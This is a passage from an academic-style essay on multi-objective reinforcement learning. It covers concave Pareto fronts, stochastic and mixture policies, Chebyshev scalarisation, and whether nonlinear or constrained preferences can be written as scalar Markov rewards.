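Suppose the gatherer has only three ways to spend a day, none of which involves chance. A whole day at the river brings (10, 0) and a whole day in the woods brings (0, 10). A divided day brings (4, 4), because walking between the two takes time. No day gives at least as much of both goods as another, so all three are on the Pareto front. With a weight of w on fish and 1 − w on wood, the river scores 10w, the woods 10(1 − w) and the divided day 4.

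For any weights, either the river or the woods scores at least 5, so a weighted sum never selects the divided day, even though it is the only one of the three policies that yields any meals. No weights selected the balanced policy at the dam either.

On a graph with fish on one axis and wood on the other, all points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, and the weights determine its slope. Maximising the score means sliding this line outwards to the last policy it touches. The point (4, 4) lies below the line that joins (10, 0) and (0, 10), so the sliding line always passes it before reaching at least one of the extremes. Researchers call such a dent a concave region of the front. Trying more weights doesn't help, because they only tilt the line. If the divided day brought (6, 6), it would lie above the line joining the extremes and win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

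Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner in the same position. One site has only the first mineral, another has only the second, and a third, poorer site has both. The owner may prefer the poorer site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, even though no choice of weights would rank it first.

### Deep Sea Treasure

The best-known test problem with a concave front is Deep Sea Treasure, which Vamplew and four co-authors described in 2011. Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem*, set out its rules. A submarine starts in the top-left corner of a grid of 10 by 11 cells and moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right. Each step costs one unit of time, and the run ends when the submarine reaches a treasure. There are ten treasures, and the more valuable ones are farther away. The quickest route to each of them is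 on the Pareto front:

| Steps | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 14 | 17 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 50 | 74 | 124 |
| Straight line between the two ends | 1 | 15 | 28 | 42 | 49 | 56 | 83 | 90 | 110 | 124 |

All eight treasures in the middle are below the line, most of them far below it. If the weight on treasure is less than about 0.13, the best policy is to take the treasure next to the start, and if it is more, to fetch the one worth 124. A crew with air for 17 steps would want the treasure worth 74, but no choice of weights makes fetching it the best policy.

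This is a clear demonstration, but on a very small problem. Cassimon and colleagues note that the submarine can reach only 60 cells and that its moves never fail, and they consider the problem not always representative of practical ones. The treasure values also differ between papers, and one later group chose values that make the front convex, which removes the dent. The benchmark shows that a dent can make weighted sums miss most of a front, but it gives little evidence of how common dents are. In the random problems of Röpke and colleagues, only about a third of the policies on the Pareto front were optimal for some weights, which suggests that dents are common.

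### The reply from stochastic policies

The gatherer could also toss a coin each morning, going to the river with probability p and to the woods otherwise. The average return is then (10p, 10 − 10p). These mixtures fill the line between the two extremes, including (5, 5) for a fair coin, so the front of average returns no longer has a dent and no longer includes the divided day.

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning: Convexity, Stationarity and Pareto Optimality*, prove that this holds for every problem with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor. The average returns that stochastic policies can achieve form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. Every point on the Pareto front is therefore optimal for some weights. They present this result as correcting a belief that researchers had held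 for more than a decade, and cite the 2008 paper by Vamplew and colleagues as one source of that belief.

A gatherer who tosses a coin in the morning has to remember the result until evening. The theorem is stronger because it covers policies that randomise afresh in each state, without memory. Lu and colleagues give their own proof and note that the result also follows from older work on occupancy measures. Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a short version of the occupancy-measure argument.

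The occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. It determines the average return on every objective i:

Vᵢ = Σ μ(s, a) × rᵢ(s, a)

Not every list of numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. The numbers can't be negative, and the visits to each state have to match the arrivals there. Let p₀(s′) be the probability that a run starts in state s′, and P(s′ | s, a) the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. Then for every state s′,

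Σ μ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ × Σ μ(s, a) × P(s′ | s, a)

where the first sum runs over actions and the second over all pairs of states and actions. If two lists meet these conditions, so does their average, because the conditions are linear. Every list that meets them also belongs to a policy without memory, which takes action a in state s with probability μ(s, a) divided by the total for s. The possible occupancy measures therefore form a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. Because the average returns are linear in μ, they form a polytope too.

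For any point v on the front, there are weights under which no policy scores higher than v. The points that are better than v on every objective fill the quadrant above and to the right of it, and no policy reaches that quadrant. The quadrant and the set of achievable points are both convex and don't overlap, so a straight line can separate them. This line passes through v, with no achievable point on its upper side, and its slope gives the weights. Neither weight can be negative, since the line would then cut into the quadrant. The argument fails with only the gatherer's three deterministic policies because they don't form a convex set. Any downward-sloping line through (4, 4) leaves at least one extreme on its upper side.

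The proof assumes that all objectives share the same transition probabilities. This assumption fails if, for example, the two objectives are the power a dam would produce under two rival rainfall forecasts. Grand-Clément shows that the front can then have dents if policies have no memory, but not if they can use memory.

### How many policies a mixture needs

Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove a limit on how many policies a user needs to mix. If there are K objectives and the utility function is strictly increasing in the average of each, any optimal policy is equivalent to a mixture of at most K deterministic policies, all on the Pareto front. This is because the optimum must lie on the surface of the polytope, whose faces have at most K − 1 dimensions, and any point on a face with d dimensions is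 a weighted average of at most d + 1 of its corners. A gatherer with two objectives therefore needs at most two policies, and the operators of a dam with three objectives need at most three.

Their setting differs slightly from that of Lu and colleagues. They consider the long-run average per step instead of a discounted total, and they assume that under any policy the process settles into a single group of states that it keeps revisiting. They also show that the policies at neighbouring corners of the polytope of occupancy measures differ in only one state, so an agent can mix two neighbours by randomising only in that state. The right probability depends on how often each policy visits it. Suppose the first policy spends 10 per cent of its steps there and the second spends 30 per cent. To get exactly halfway between their values, the agent must act like the first policy on only 25 per cent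 of its visits, since 50 per cent would favour the first policy too much.

Maximizing weighted sums can find every deterministic policy used in such a mixture, since each is optimal for some positive weights. It doesn't determine the mixing proportions, which depend on the user's utility function.

Some of the critics had accepted much of this long before 2023. In 2009, Vamplew and three co-authors proposed mixture policies built from deterministic policies found by ordinary scalarised learning. In the 2013 survey, Roijers and colleagues, Vamplew among them, recommended a convex coverage set for users who accept stochastic policies, even if their utility is nonlinear, and the larger Pareto coverage set for users who insist on deterministic policies. Lu and colleagues name the survey as another source of the mistaken belief, which seems a little unfair. Their main advance on it is that the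 agent need not remember which policy it randomly chose.

### When a mixture is no substitute

The reply succeeds under SER, because the gatherer's coin toss is worth more than the divided day. This leaves open whether it is rational to prefer a toss to both of its possible results. But under ESR the toss is worth 0, so no mixture of the extremes makes up for losing the divided day.

The proof can't be extended to ESR because an occupancy measure contains only averages. Suppose one gatherer spends half of every day at the river and half in the woods, while another spends each day at only one of them and divides the days equally between the two. Ignoring the walk, both gatherers have the same occupancy measure, but only the first can cook in the evening, because cooking requires supplies from both places.

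The submarine example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the submarine fetches the treasure worth 124 on eight trips out of nine and the treasure worth 1 on the ninth. Its trips then average 17 steps and about 110 in treasure, far more than the 74 available on a 17-step route. A company that runs a fleet of submarines and must keep average travel time to 17 steps should choose this mixture. It would not suit a crew with air for only 17 steps, who would suffocate on eight trips out of nine.

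Randomising can also be unacceptable in itself. Roijers and colleagues say that a stochastic policy may be unethical in clinical treatment. Grand-Clément adds that it may be hard to explain to practitioners why part of a decision depends on a random number generator. Clinical trials do randomise, but with the patients' consent and because nobody yet knows which treatment is better. Good averages would not justify a hospital giving half its patients an effective drug with terrible side effects and the other half a harmless but ineffective one.

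A mixture doesn't have to depend on chance, though. The gatherer could fish on odd days and cut wood on even ones. With perfect storage, this averages exactly five meals a day over every two days, while a coin toss may take much longer to settle near that average. Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues (2017), in *Steering approaches to Pareto-optimal multiobjective reinforcement learning*, tested two algorithms that learn policies that change over time, and found substantial improvements over stationary deterministic policies. Alternating still only helps users whose surplus from one day can make up for a shortage on the next.

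### The tie problem

Even under SER, a learner won't necessarily find a policy that is optimal for its weights. With equal weights on fish and wood, the river, the woods and every mixture of the two score 5. The weighted sum therefore doesn't favour the fair coin, and a learner that maximises it may well choose a whole day at the river. Changing the weights doesn't help. With 0.51 on fish, the river scores 5.1 and the fair coin still scores 5.

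Lu and colleagues explain that this is typical. In one of their examples, with two states and two actions, three deterministic policies lie on the Pareto front, with average returns of (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2). The first is best when the weight on the first objective is below 1/6, the second when it is between 1/6 and 1/2, and the third when it is above 1/2. A user might want (9.5, 5), halfway between the second and the third. This is optimal only when the weight is exactly 1/2, and then the second and third policies are equally good. In such problems, almost all weights lead to a deterministic policy, even though almost all Pareto-optimal values require a stochastic one. Most learning algorithms add to the problem because they also favour deterministic policies.

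Their solution is to add a small bonus for randomness to the reward. For the gatherer, who goes to the river with probability p, the score becomes

10wp + 10(1 − w)(1 − p) + αH(p)

where H(p) is the entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is highest at p = 0.5, and α sets the size of the bonus. With α = 1, the best p is 0.5 at equal weights, about 0.55 when the weight on fish is 0.51, and about 0.88 when it is 0.6. Each choice of weights now has its own mixture, and a small change in the weights causes only a small change in behaviour. The price is that the agent also randomises where this has no benefit. In one of their tests, on a simulated hopping robot, too large a bonus reduced the final performance.

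Across four simulated robots, with five training runs each, the method did better than two earlier ones based on weighted sums. Lu and colleagues scored it by its average return under randomly drawn weights, so the results show that the bonus makes learning more stable for users with linear utilities. The experiments did not test whether a user with a nonlinear utility would get the mixture they want, and such a user would still have to search for the right weights.

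### Chebyshev scalarisation

Chebyshev scalarisation takes a different route and replaces the weighted sum with a distance. It starts from a utopian point z, which combines the best achievable value on each objective, plus a small constant. It then selects the policy whose largest weighted shortfall from that point is smallest:

minimise over policies: the largest of wᵢ × (zᵢ − Vᵢ)

Consider the gatherer's three deterministic policies with equal weights. If we ignore the small constant and set z to (10, 10), the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 × 10 = 5 for both the river and the woods, but only 0.5 × 6 = 3 for the divided day, which therefore wins. Points with the same score now lie along a right-angled corner instead of a straight line, so a point in a dent can score best.

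The method also breaks ties. If the gatherer may randomise, a weight of w on fish selects the average return (10w, 10 − 10w), so a weight of 0.6 gives (6, 4) and no other mixture ties with it. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes this point with a similar example and proves that, as the weights vary, Chebyshev scalarisation can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, whether or not the agent may randomise. For some weights, it may also return a policy that another policy matches on some objectives and beats on the rest. The paper gives efficient learning algorithms only for stochastic policies and leaves the deterministic case open.

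These results support the critics of weighted sums, since a Chebyshev score is a nonlinear utility function applied to average returns. For a user who cares about each run, it is no better suited than a weighted sum, unless the policies are deterministic and the environment, like Deep Sea Treasure, has no randomness.

### What the experiments found

Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé were the first to test the method in reinforcement learning, in 2013. In *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, they trained agents on Deep Sea Treasure using a table with a separate estimate of the return for each objective. In each state, the agent combined each action's estimates into one score, using either a weighted sum or the Chebyshev distance, and usually took the action with the best score. They tried eleven settings of the weights and repeated the experiment 50 times.

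The weighted sum found two of the ten policies on the front, and Chebyshev found eight. Seven of the weighted sum's eleven weight settings led to the treasure worth 124 and the other four to the treasure worth 1, which matches the arithmetic for a discount factor of 0.9. A second test used a car that has to rock its way out of a valley while minimizing time, accelerations and reversals. The front for this problem contains 470 policies. With 64 weight settings, the weighted sum found 25 non-dominated policies and Chebyshev found 38.

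Van Moffaert and colleagues considered it an advantage that Chebyshev scalarization depended less on the weights. With one fixed set of weights, an agent found six different optimal policies while learning. A user who had chosen the weights to get a particular trade-off might see this as a defect.

Shah and Jeewa repeated the comparison in 2025 with standardised software and added Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of non-dominated return vectors for each action instead of merging them. They trained for 400,000 steps on Deep Sea Treasure and averaged over ten trials. The weighted sum again found two of the ten policies, Chebyshev found three, and Pareto Q-learning found nine. Both scalarised learners often found good policies during training and then lost them. This probably explains part of Chebyshev's drop from eight policies in 2013 to three, because Shah and Jeewa counted one current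 policy per setting of the weights, while in 2013 a single setting could contribute several.

Pareto Q-learning did even better than reported, because it found the whole Pareto front. The policy it missed goes to the treasure worth 24, but that policy is dominated. With a discount factor of 0.9, the treasure is worth 6.78 and the trip has a time penalty of 7.46, while going to the treasure worth 16 yields 6.89 with a penalty of 6.13.

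It is less clear that the weighted sum did badly. No learner could have found more than two policies with it, since no other policy is optimal for any weights. Both experiments also counted deterministic policies and ignored mixtures. The company with the fleet needs only the two extreme policies, because mixtures of them beat every treasure in between, but those two policies are nearly useless to the crew with limited air. The count is the same for both users, so it doesn't measure how useful the policies are to either.

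Shah and Jeewa's second environment, Four-Room, gives a less one-sided result. The agent collects three kinds of shapes on its way to a goal, and each kind is a separate objective. Pareto Q-learning could not handle the number of states and actions, so they compared only the two scalarised methods, with 64 settings of the weights and 800,000 steps of training. The weighted sum found more non-dominated policies than Chebyshev, 12 against 9 in their table and 14 against 11 in their text, and the two sets had no policies in common. A method that can reach concave parts of the front evidently does not always find more policies in practice. The true front of Four-Room is unknown, so nobody can say how many policies either method missed.

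## Whether a nonlinear preference can be written as a scalar reward

A scalar reward need not be a weighted sum of the existing objectives. If no weights give the right behaviour, a designer could replace the original rewards with a new number for every action in every state. A user with a nonlinear utility function would lose nothing if these numbers expressed the same preferences. Whether such numbers exist depends on how much of the user's ranking they must reproduce, what information the state includes, and whether the utility applies to each run or to averages over runs.

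### Ranking every policy

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions with very different numbers mean the same thing if they rank all policies in the same order.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use this standard. They consider a user who ranks all policies, including stochastic ones, by their expected returns on several objectives. The ranking can follow any rule, so their result covers every utility function under SER. They ask when a single Markov reward produces the same ranking with the same states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. Their theorem is that if any Markov reward does, then so does one of the form

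R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a)

where R₁ to Rₖ are the original rewards. Designing a new reward from scratch therefore gains nothing. Either fixed weights can express the ranking or no Markov reward can.

The proof again uses the occupancy measure, since the expected return on any reward is linear in it. If a policy gives every action some chance, small changes to it can shift its occupancy measure in any direction the environment allows. If one of these shifts leaves the expected return on every original objective unchanged, the user is indifferent to it, so the expected return on the new reward can't change either. By a standard fact of linear algebra, a linear function that stays constant whenever k other linear functions do is a weighted sum of those k functions.

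Skalse and Abate describe the theorem as an analogue of Harsanyi's. Harsanyi assumed finitely many outcomes and preferences over every lottery on them. Their version allows infinitely many possible runs and requires preferences only over the lotteries that some policy can produce.

Several popular rules fail the test, including strict priority, under which the second objective only breaks ties on the first. If the second objective has any weight in a weighted sum, a large enough gain on it outweighs a small enough loss on the first, but if it has no weight, the sum can't break ties. The only exceptions are cases in which the objectives don't compete for priority, such as when they rank all policies identically or in exactly opposite orders.

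The maximin rule ranks policies by their lowest expected return across the objectives. No Markov reward can express this rule unless the same objective is the lowest under every policy. A Markov reward cannot express a rule that counts how many objectives reach a required level, because the count jumps between whole numbers while an expected return changes gradually with the policy. It also cannot express a rule that maximises one objective once another has reached a threshold, unless all policies or none reach the threshold, or both objectives rank policies the same way.

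In the same paper, Skalse and Abate also prove that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable infinite histories in the same order, one return must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, at least when the discount factor is 0.5 or more. So no Markov reward has a return equal to the logarithm of another reward's return, or to any other standard risk-averse function of it. This counts against the claim by Silver and his co-authors that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse utilities.

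An environment shaped like a tree, where only one route leads to each state, is an exception. There, a scalar reward can express any transformation of the return. Skalse and Abate give this case little weight, because the designer would have to know the environment in detail and the reward would not carry over to another one. But it shows that the difficulty arises when the current state doesn't determine everything that has happened. In a tree it does, and in other environments a designer can add information about the past to the state.

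### Getting only the best policy right

A user who will run only one policy may not care how the reward ranks the others. For any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, a reward of 0 for the action the policy chooses and −1 for any other action makes that policy optimal. Skalse and Abate give this construction in an appendix and consider the question trivial when only the optimal policy matters. The construction also has little practical use, since a designer who already knows the best policy doesn't need to train an agent.

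For strict priorities, a designer can get the best policy without knowing it in advance. Suppose the operators of a dam put flood safety before power and have three deterministic policies:

| Policy | Safety | Power | 60 × safety + power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 0 | 600 |
| Productive | 9 | 50 | 590 |
| Wasteful | 9 | 0 | 540 |

Any nonzero difference in safety between two of these policies is at least 1, and power never differs by more than 50. Any weight above 50 on safety therefore makes the careful policy best, as strict priority requires. In general, the weight must exceed the largest difference in power divided by the smallest nonzero difference in safety. A problem with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, so a large enough weight always exists. But the designer needs some idea of the range of possible returns to choose it.

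The weighted sum still ranks the other policies wrongly. A policy that is careful on 1 per cent of runs and wasteful on the rest averages 9.01 for safety and 0 for power. Strict priority puts it above the productive policy, but the weighted sum puts it below, at 540.6 against 590. A larger weight on safety would fix this case, but the error would return for a mixture with a smaller share of careful runs. Vamplew and colleagues are therefore right that strict priorities have no scalar form if they mean the whole ranking, but wrong if they mean only the optimal policy in a finite problem.

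Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly because training rarely finds the best one in a complex environment, so the order of the imperfect ones matters too. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* gives the same reason. This is a good reason to look beyond the optimal policy, but it doesn't require every pair of policies to be in the right order. For example, few operators would object if their agent learned the productive policy instead of one that is wasteful 99 per cent of the time. It would be more useful to measure how much utility a user loses when the agent trains on the best available scalar approximation. Skalse and Abate leave that question for future work.

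### A two-step example

The smallest version of the gatherer's problem has two steps. At each step, the agent adds 1 to either x or y. The utility of the run is the smaller of the two totals, so a run with one of each is worth 1 and a run with two of the same is worth 0.

If the state never changes, a Markov reward assigns some amount a to every x and b to every y. Two x's then total 2a, two y's total 2b, and one of each totals a + b. Because a + b is halfway between 2a and 2b, one of each can tie for best but can never be strictly best.

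It helps a little to let the reward depend on the step. Let a₁ and b₁ be the payments for x and y at the first step, and a₂ and b₂ those at the second. Then

(a₁ + a₂) + (b₁ + b₂) = (a₁ + b₂) + (b₁ + a₂)

The left side adds up the rewards for the two runs that repeat an action, and the right side adds up the rewards for the two runs that don't. The designer can make x followed by y the best run by rewarding x at the first step and y at the second. But the two mixed orders can't both earn more reward than both repetitions, because the two sides are equal. An agent needs both orders if chance decides what it collects first, as in the example by Vamplew and Foale.

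Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found this obstacle in a more general setting. They imagine a designer who must convey a set of acceptable policies to a learning agent through a reward. In one example with two states and two actions, a policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each state. Any Markov reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal, because choosing any optimal action in each state gives an optimal policy. An instruction to keep moving in one direction across a grid, whichever direction that is, can't be expressed as a Markov reward for the same reason.

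Their algorithm finds a suitable reward whenever one exists and otherwise reports that none exists. They ran it on small environments, typically with four states and three actions, drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could not express some of the sets, and failures tended to be more common when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. The failures are therefore not confined to contrived cases, but the experiments don't measure how often they affect real tasks, since few people want a random set of policies.

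A vector reward with thresholds can represent the preference in this example. Requiring at least one x and at least one y accepts xy and yx and rejects xx and yy. This is a simple case of Miura's result on vector rewards.

### Adding the accrued reward to the state

A scalar reward can also handle the example if the state includes the accrued reward, meaning the totals of x and y so far. The designer then pays the agent the change in utility at each step:

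| Totals so far | Reward for x | Reward for y |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

Both mixed orders now give a reward of 1, and both repetitions give 0. The reward is Markov because it depends only on the current state and action, and the state now includes the relevant history.

The method works for any utility function of the totals. If C is the vector of totals before a step and r is the reward vector of that step, the agent receives

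u(C + r) − u(C)

Over a run without discounting, these changes add up to u(G) − u(0), where G is the return vector. The average over runs is E[u(G)] − u(0), which is the ESR value minus a constant. The scalar reward therefore ranks all policies in the same order as ESR. If the original rewards are discounted, the state must also record the number of steps so far, so that each new reward is added to the totals with the right discount.

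This doesn't contradict the theorems of Skalse and Abate, which apply to a fixed set of states. It turns an ESR problem into an ordinary MDP. For instance, if a run has a fixed number of steps and finitely many possible totals, some deterministic policy that can use the totals is optimal. Abel and Ho mention recent work by Ávila Pires and colleagues that adds a running total, called a stock, so that an agent can pursue goals such as keeping a return within a certain range.

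Sutton's hypothesis therefore holds for a user with a known utility function under ESR, and neither the goal nor the agent requires a vector reward. The larger state can make learning harder, though, and someone still has to measure each objective separately to update the totals.

### Why a larger state does not help with averages

Under SER, no enlargement of the state lets a scalar reward express the preference. In the two-step example, a coin toss between two x's and two y's has a value of 1 under SER, although each of those runs is worth 0.

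If the state recorded the entire history and the designer could attach any reward to any history, the expected return of the coin toss would still lie halfway between the returns of the two runs. The toss therefore can't rank above both, so a preference that violates independence in this way can't be written as a scalar reward, even one with unlimited memory.

SER depends on information that isn't in the history. A history of two x's looks the same whether the agent always chooses x or chose by tossing a coin. To capture SER, a reward would have to depend on what the agent would have done on other runs.

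The same problem affects a common way of avoiding risk, subtracting a penalty for variance from the average return. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, the agent should choose the number it didn't receive the first time, so that the total is always 1. They attribute the problem to their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, and say that a larger state overcomes it.

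A larger state lets the agent learn the right policy here, but it can't express the preference itself. With a penalty of four times the variance, a certain return of 0 scores 0 and a certain return of 1 scores 1. A fair coin toss between them has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5, which is worse than either certain return. The expected value of a scalar reward would put the toss halfway between them. The variance penalty therefore also violates independence.

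An agent can still pursue some SER goals by maximising a scalar reward that keeps changing. The smaller of two averages equals the lowest weighted average that any choice of weights can produce:

min(x, y) = the lowest value of wx + (1 − w)y for w between 0 and 1

One program can therefore search for the weights under which the agent currently scores worst, while the agent learns to do well under those weights. If the agent collects too much x, the weight moves to y. Tom Zahavy and three co-authors developed this approach in 2021 for a broad class of goals, including every concave utility function of average returns. At each moment the agent has an ordinary scalar reward, but no single reward in the sequence expresses the goal. In the two-step example, the weights settle at one half each, where every policy scores the same.

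### Constraints on averages

Designers often want to maximise one objective while keeping others above a limit. Csaba Szepesvári, a reinforcement learning researcher, gives the example of a government that has to slow the spread of a virus while maintaining economic productivity. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020), he uses a two-state example to explain why such problems differ from ordinary MDPs.

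Suppose the process starts in the left state with probability 0.8 and in the right state otherwise, and only the first step counts. In the right state, the agent receives 1 on both rewards. In the left state, it can stay and receive (0, 0), or move right and receive (1, −1). The goal is to maximise the average of the first reward while keeping the average of the second at or above zero.

| Choice in the left state | Average first reward | Average second reward |
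|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Always move | 1 | −0.6 |
| Move with probability 0.25 | 0.4 | 0 |

Always moving breaks the limit. Moving a quarter of the time meets it exactly and earns twice as much as always staying, so the best policy is stochastic. Since an ordinary MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, no Markov reward on these two states can make the stochastic policy the only optimal policy.

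Maximising a weighted sum r₁ + λr₂ gives the agent no reason to prefer a probability of 0.25, whatever the value of λ. Moving gives a reward of 1 − λ and staying gives 0, so the agent always moves if λ is below 1 and always stays if λ is above 1. The right weight is exactly 1, but at that weight every probability gives the same expected reward. Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the assumption that maximising a weighted sum is enough. Weighted sums have the same problem with ties when used with mixture policies.

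As with Zahavy's method, the agent can find the right mixture if λ keeps changing during learning. Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is too limited for problems with such constraints, but he does not conclude that researchers should abandon scalar methods. Since the solution uses a scalar method at every stage, he argues that they should prioritize understanding the simpler problem thoroughly.

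Bowling and colleagues reply that constrained goals violate independence and continuity. Both violations occur in Szepesvári's example. Staying, worth (0, 0), is allowed and moving, worth (1, −1), is not, so the user prefers staying. Mixing each option half and half with a start in the right state, worth (1, 1), gives (0.5, 0.5) for staying and (1, 0) for moving. Both mixtures are allowed, and the one with moving has the higher first reward, so the user now prefers it, a reversal that independence forbids.

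For continuity, compare (1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, −1), which the user prefers in that order. Mixing even a tiny chance of the last option into the first pushes the average second reward below zero, so the mixture is worse than (0, 0). Without that chance it is better. There is no break-even point in between. (The illustration of continuity by Bowling and colleagues is inconsistent, because it treats as forbidden a history that must be allowed in their illustration of independence, but their claim is correct.)

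Because of this violation, the correct action in the left state depends on a start that didn't happen. Under the plan made beforehand, the agent moves a quarter of the time in the left state, because a start on the right would leave some slack in the limit. But if the agent learns that it has started on the left, and the limit now applies to the average from there, it must always stay.

Whether this is irrational depends on what the average represents. A company might have a thousand plants, of which 800 start on the left and 200 on the right. The 200 plants have a real surplus, which the company can sensibly use at some of the others. For a single plant that runs once, the surplus would exist only in a case that never occurred.

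### Fairness and the independence axiom

Peter Diamond's 1967 objection to Harsanyi is the best-known defence of preferences that break independence. Suppose Ann and Ben are equally ill and a doctor has one dose of a medicine. The doctor is indifferent between giving it to Ann, with payoffs (1, 0), and giving it to Ben, with payoffs (0, 1). Independence then implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving the dose to Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Ben a fair chance. SER with the smaller of the two averages as the utility also ranks the toss higher, since it values the toss at 0.5 and either certain choice at 0.

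The usual reply, which the philosopher John Broome developed, is that the description of the outcomes is incomplete. Ann gets the medicine whether Ben loses a fair toss or the doctor simply passes him over, but these are different outcomes because Ben is treated fairly only in the first. Once the outcomes include fairness, the doctor can prefer the toss without violating independence.

This also means that a scalar reward can represent the preference. The state records whether a draw took place, and the reward is higher if it did. But the draw has to be a visible event, such as an actual coin toss. Private randomisation inside the agent's policy isn't recorded in the history, so the reward can't depend on it.

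Redescribing the outcomes also helps the decision-maker stop randomizing. The economist Mark Machina imagined a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. Abigail wins, but Benjamin points out that his mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat outright, and demands another toss. If her preferences depend only on the chances still ahead, his argument holds, and he could repeat it after every toss he loses. She can refuse if she counts the toss that has already taken place as part of the outcome.

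But the reply weakens the independence axiom. If any feature of the procedure can become part of the outcome, the axiom rules out very little, and it becomes harder to say what evidence would count against the reward hypothesis. The designer also has to think of fairness in advance and decide how much a fair draw is worth. I suspect few designers would do this for an agent that allocates, say, hospital beds.

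The usual reply, which the philosopher John Broome developed, is that the description of the outcomes is incomplete. The doctor has treated Ben fairly if Ben loses a fair draw, but not if the doctor simply passes him over.

Fairness to Ben depends on what could have happened to him, and other goals also depend on what could happen as well as what does. Skalse and Abate give the example of instructing an agent to always be able to return to its starting state. In any one environment, a designer can list the states the agent can't return from and penalise it for entering them, so an ordinary reward is enough. But the list differs between environments, and no single reward works in all of them. To make the list, the designer also has to know things the agent was supposed to learn.

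### Objectives with different discount rates

Even a plain sum of objectives can be impossible to write as a Markov reward if the objectives discount the future at different rates. Pitis illustrates this with an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. Play pays 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, so its value lies mostly in the present. Work pays 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives:

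| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst of the four plans. A Markov reward can't make the best plan strictly best, because there is only one state and the plan requires different actions in it.

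The general result adds dynamic consistency to the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem. Dynamic consistency means that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match the preferences held tomorrow. Pitis proves that if each objective has some influence, no overall ranking can meet all these conditions for every combination of discount factors.

By Harsanyi's theorem, the overall value is a weighted sum of the values on each objective, with fixed weights wᵢ. If two plans begin with the same step and their continuations differ by Δᵢ on objective i, the overall difference tomorrow will be the sum of wᵢΔᵢ. Today, it is the sum of wᵢγᵢΔᵢ, where γᵢ is the discount factor for objective i. The two sums can give the same preference between every pair of plans only if one is a fixed multiple of the other, so all the discount factors must be equal.

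The agent can avoid this problem by changing the weights over time. After each step, it multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. After playing once, it gives play a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Always working is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more before working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. Adding just one number per objective to the state makes the reward Markov again.

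This solution lets the first day's preferences determine what the agent does on all later days, which is hard to justify if the agent serves several generations. Pitis proposes letting the old weights fade. In one example, the agent's taste shifts over the first ten steps towards occasional play. With very slow fading, it plays once, works for 50 steps and then plays every tenth step. By the first day's standards, this plan is worth 3.198, almost the maximum of 3.200.

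A defender of scalar reward could argue that the discount factors should be the same. Pitis acknowledges that a single correct rate of time preference would remove the problem, but leaves open whether one exists. If a household robot serves two people, one more patient than the other, it is unclear who would set that rate.

### How the ways of stating goals compare

In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Rohan Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of stating a goal. One is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. This gives only a partial order, because in many pairs each can produce some ranking that the other cannot. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive forms is practical to optimise in general.

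They prove that five of the forms can each express a task that the other four can't. One applies a nonlinear function to the expected return, as SER does. Regularised reinforcement learning adds a term that depends on the policy itself, such as a bonus for randomness. Limit-average reward is the average reward per step in the very long run. Linear temporal logic is used to state conditions on a run, such as eventually reaching a goal and always avoiding fire. A reward machine has a small memory that changes as events occur, and its reward depends on what the memory contains.

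Reward machines and temporal logic can both handle the two-step example. A reward machine only needs to remember whether the agent has collected nothing, an x or a y. In temporal logic, the condition is that x and y each happen at some point. Neither can express the SER preference for a coin toss between two x's and two y's, because both evaluate one run at a time.

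## Whether nonlinear utilities can be learned in practice

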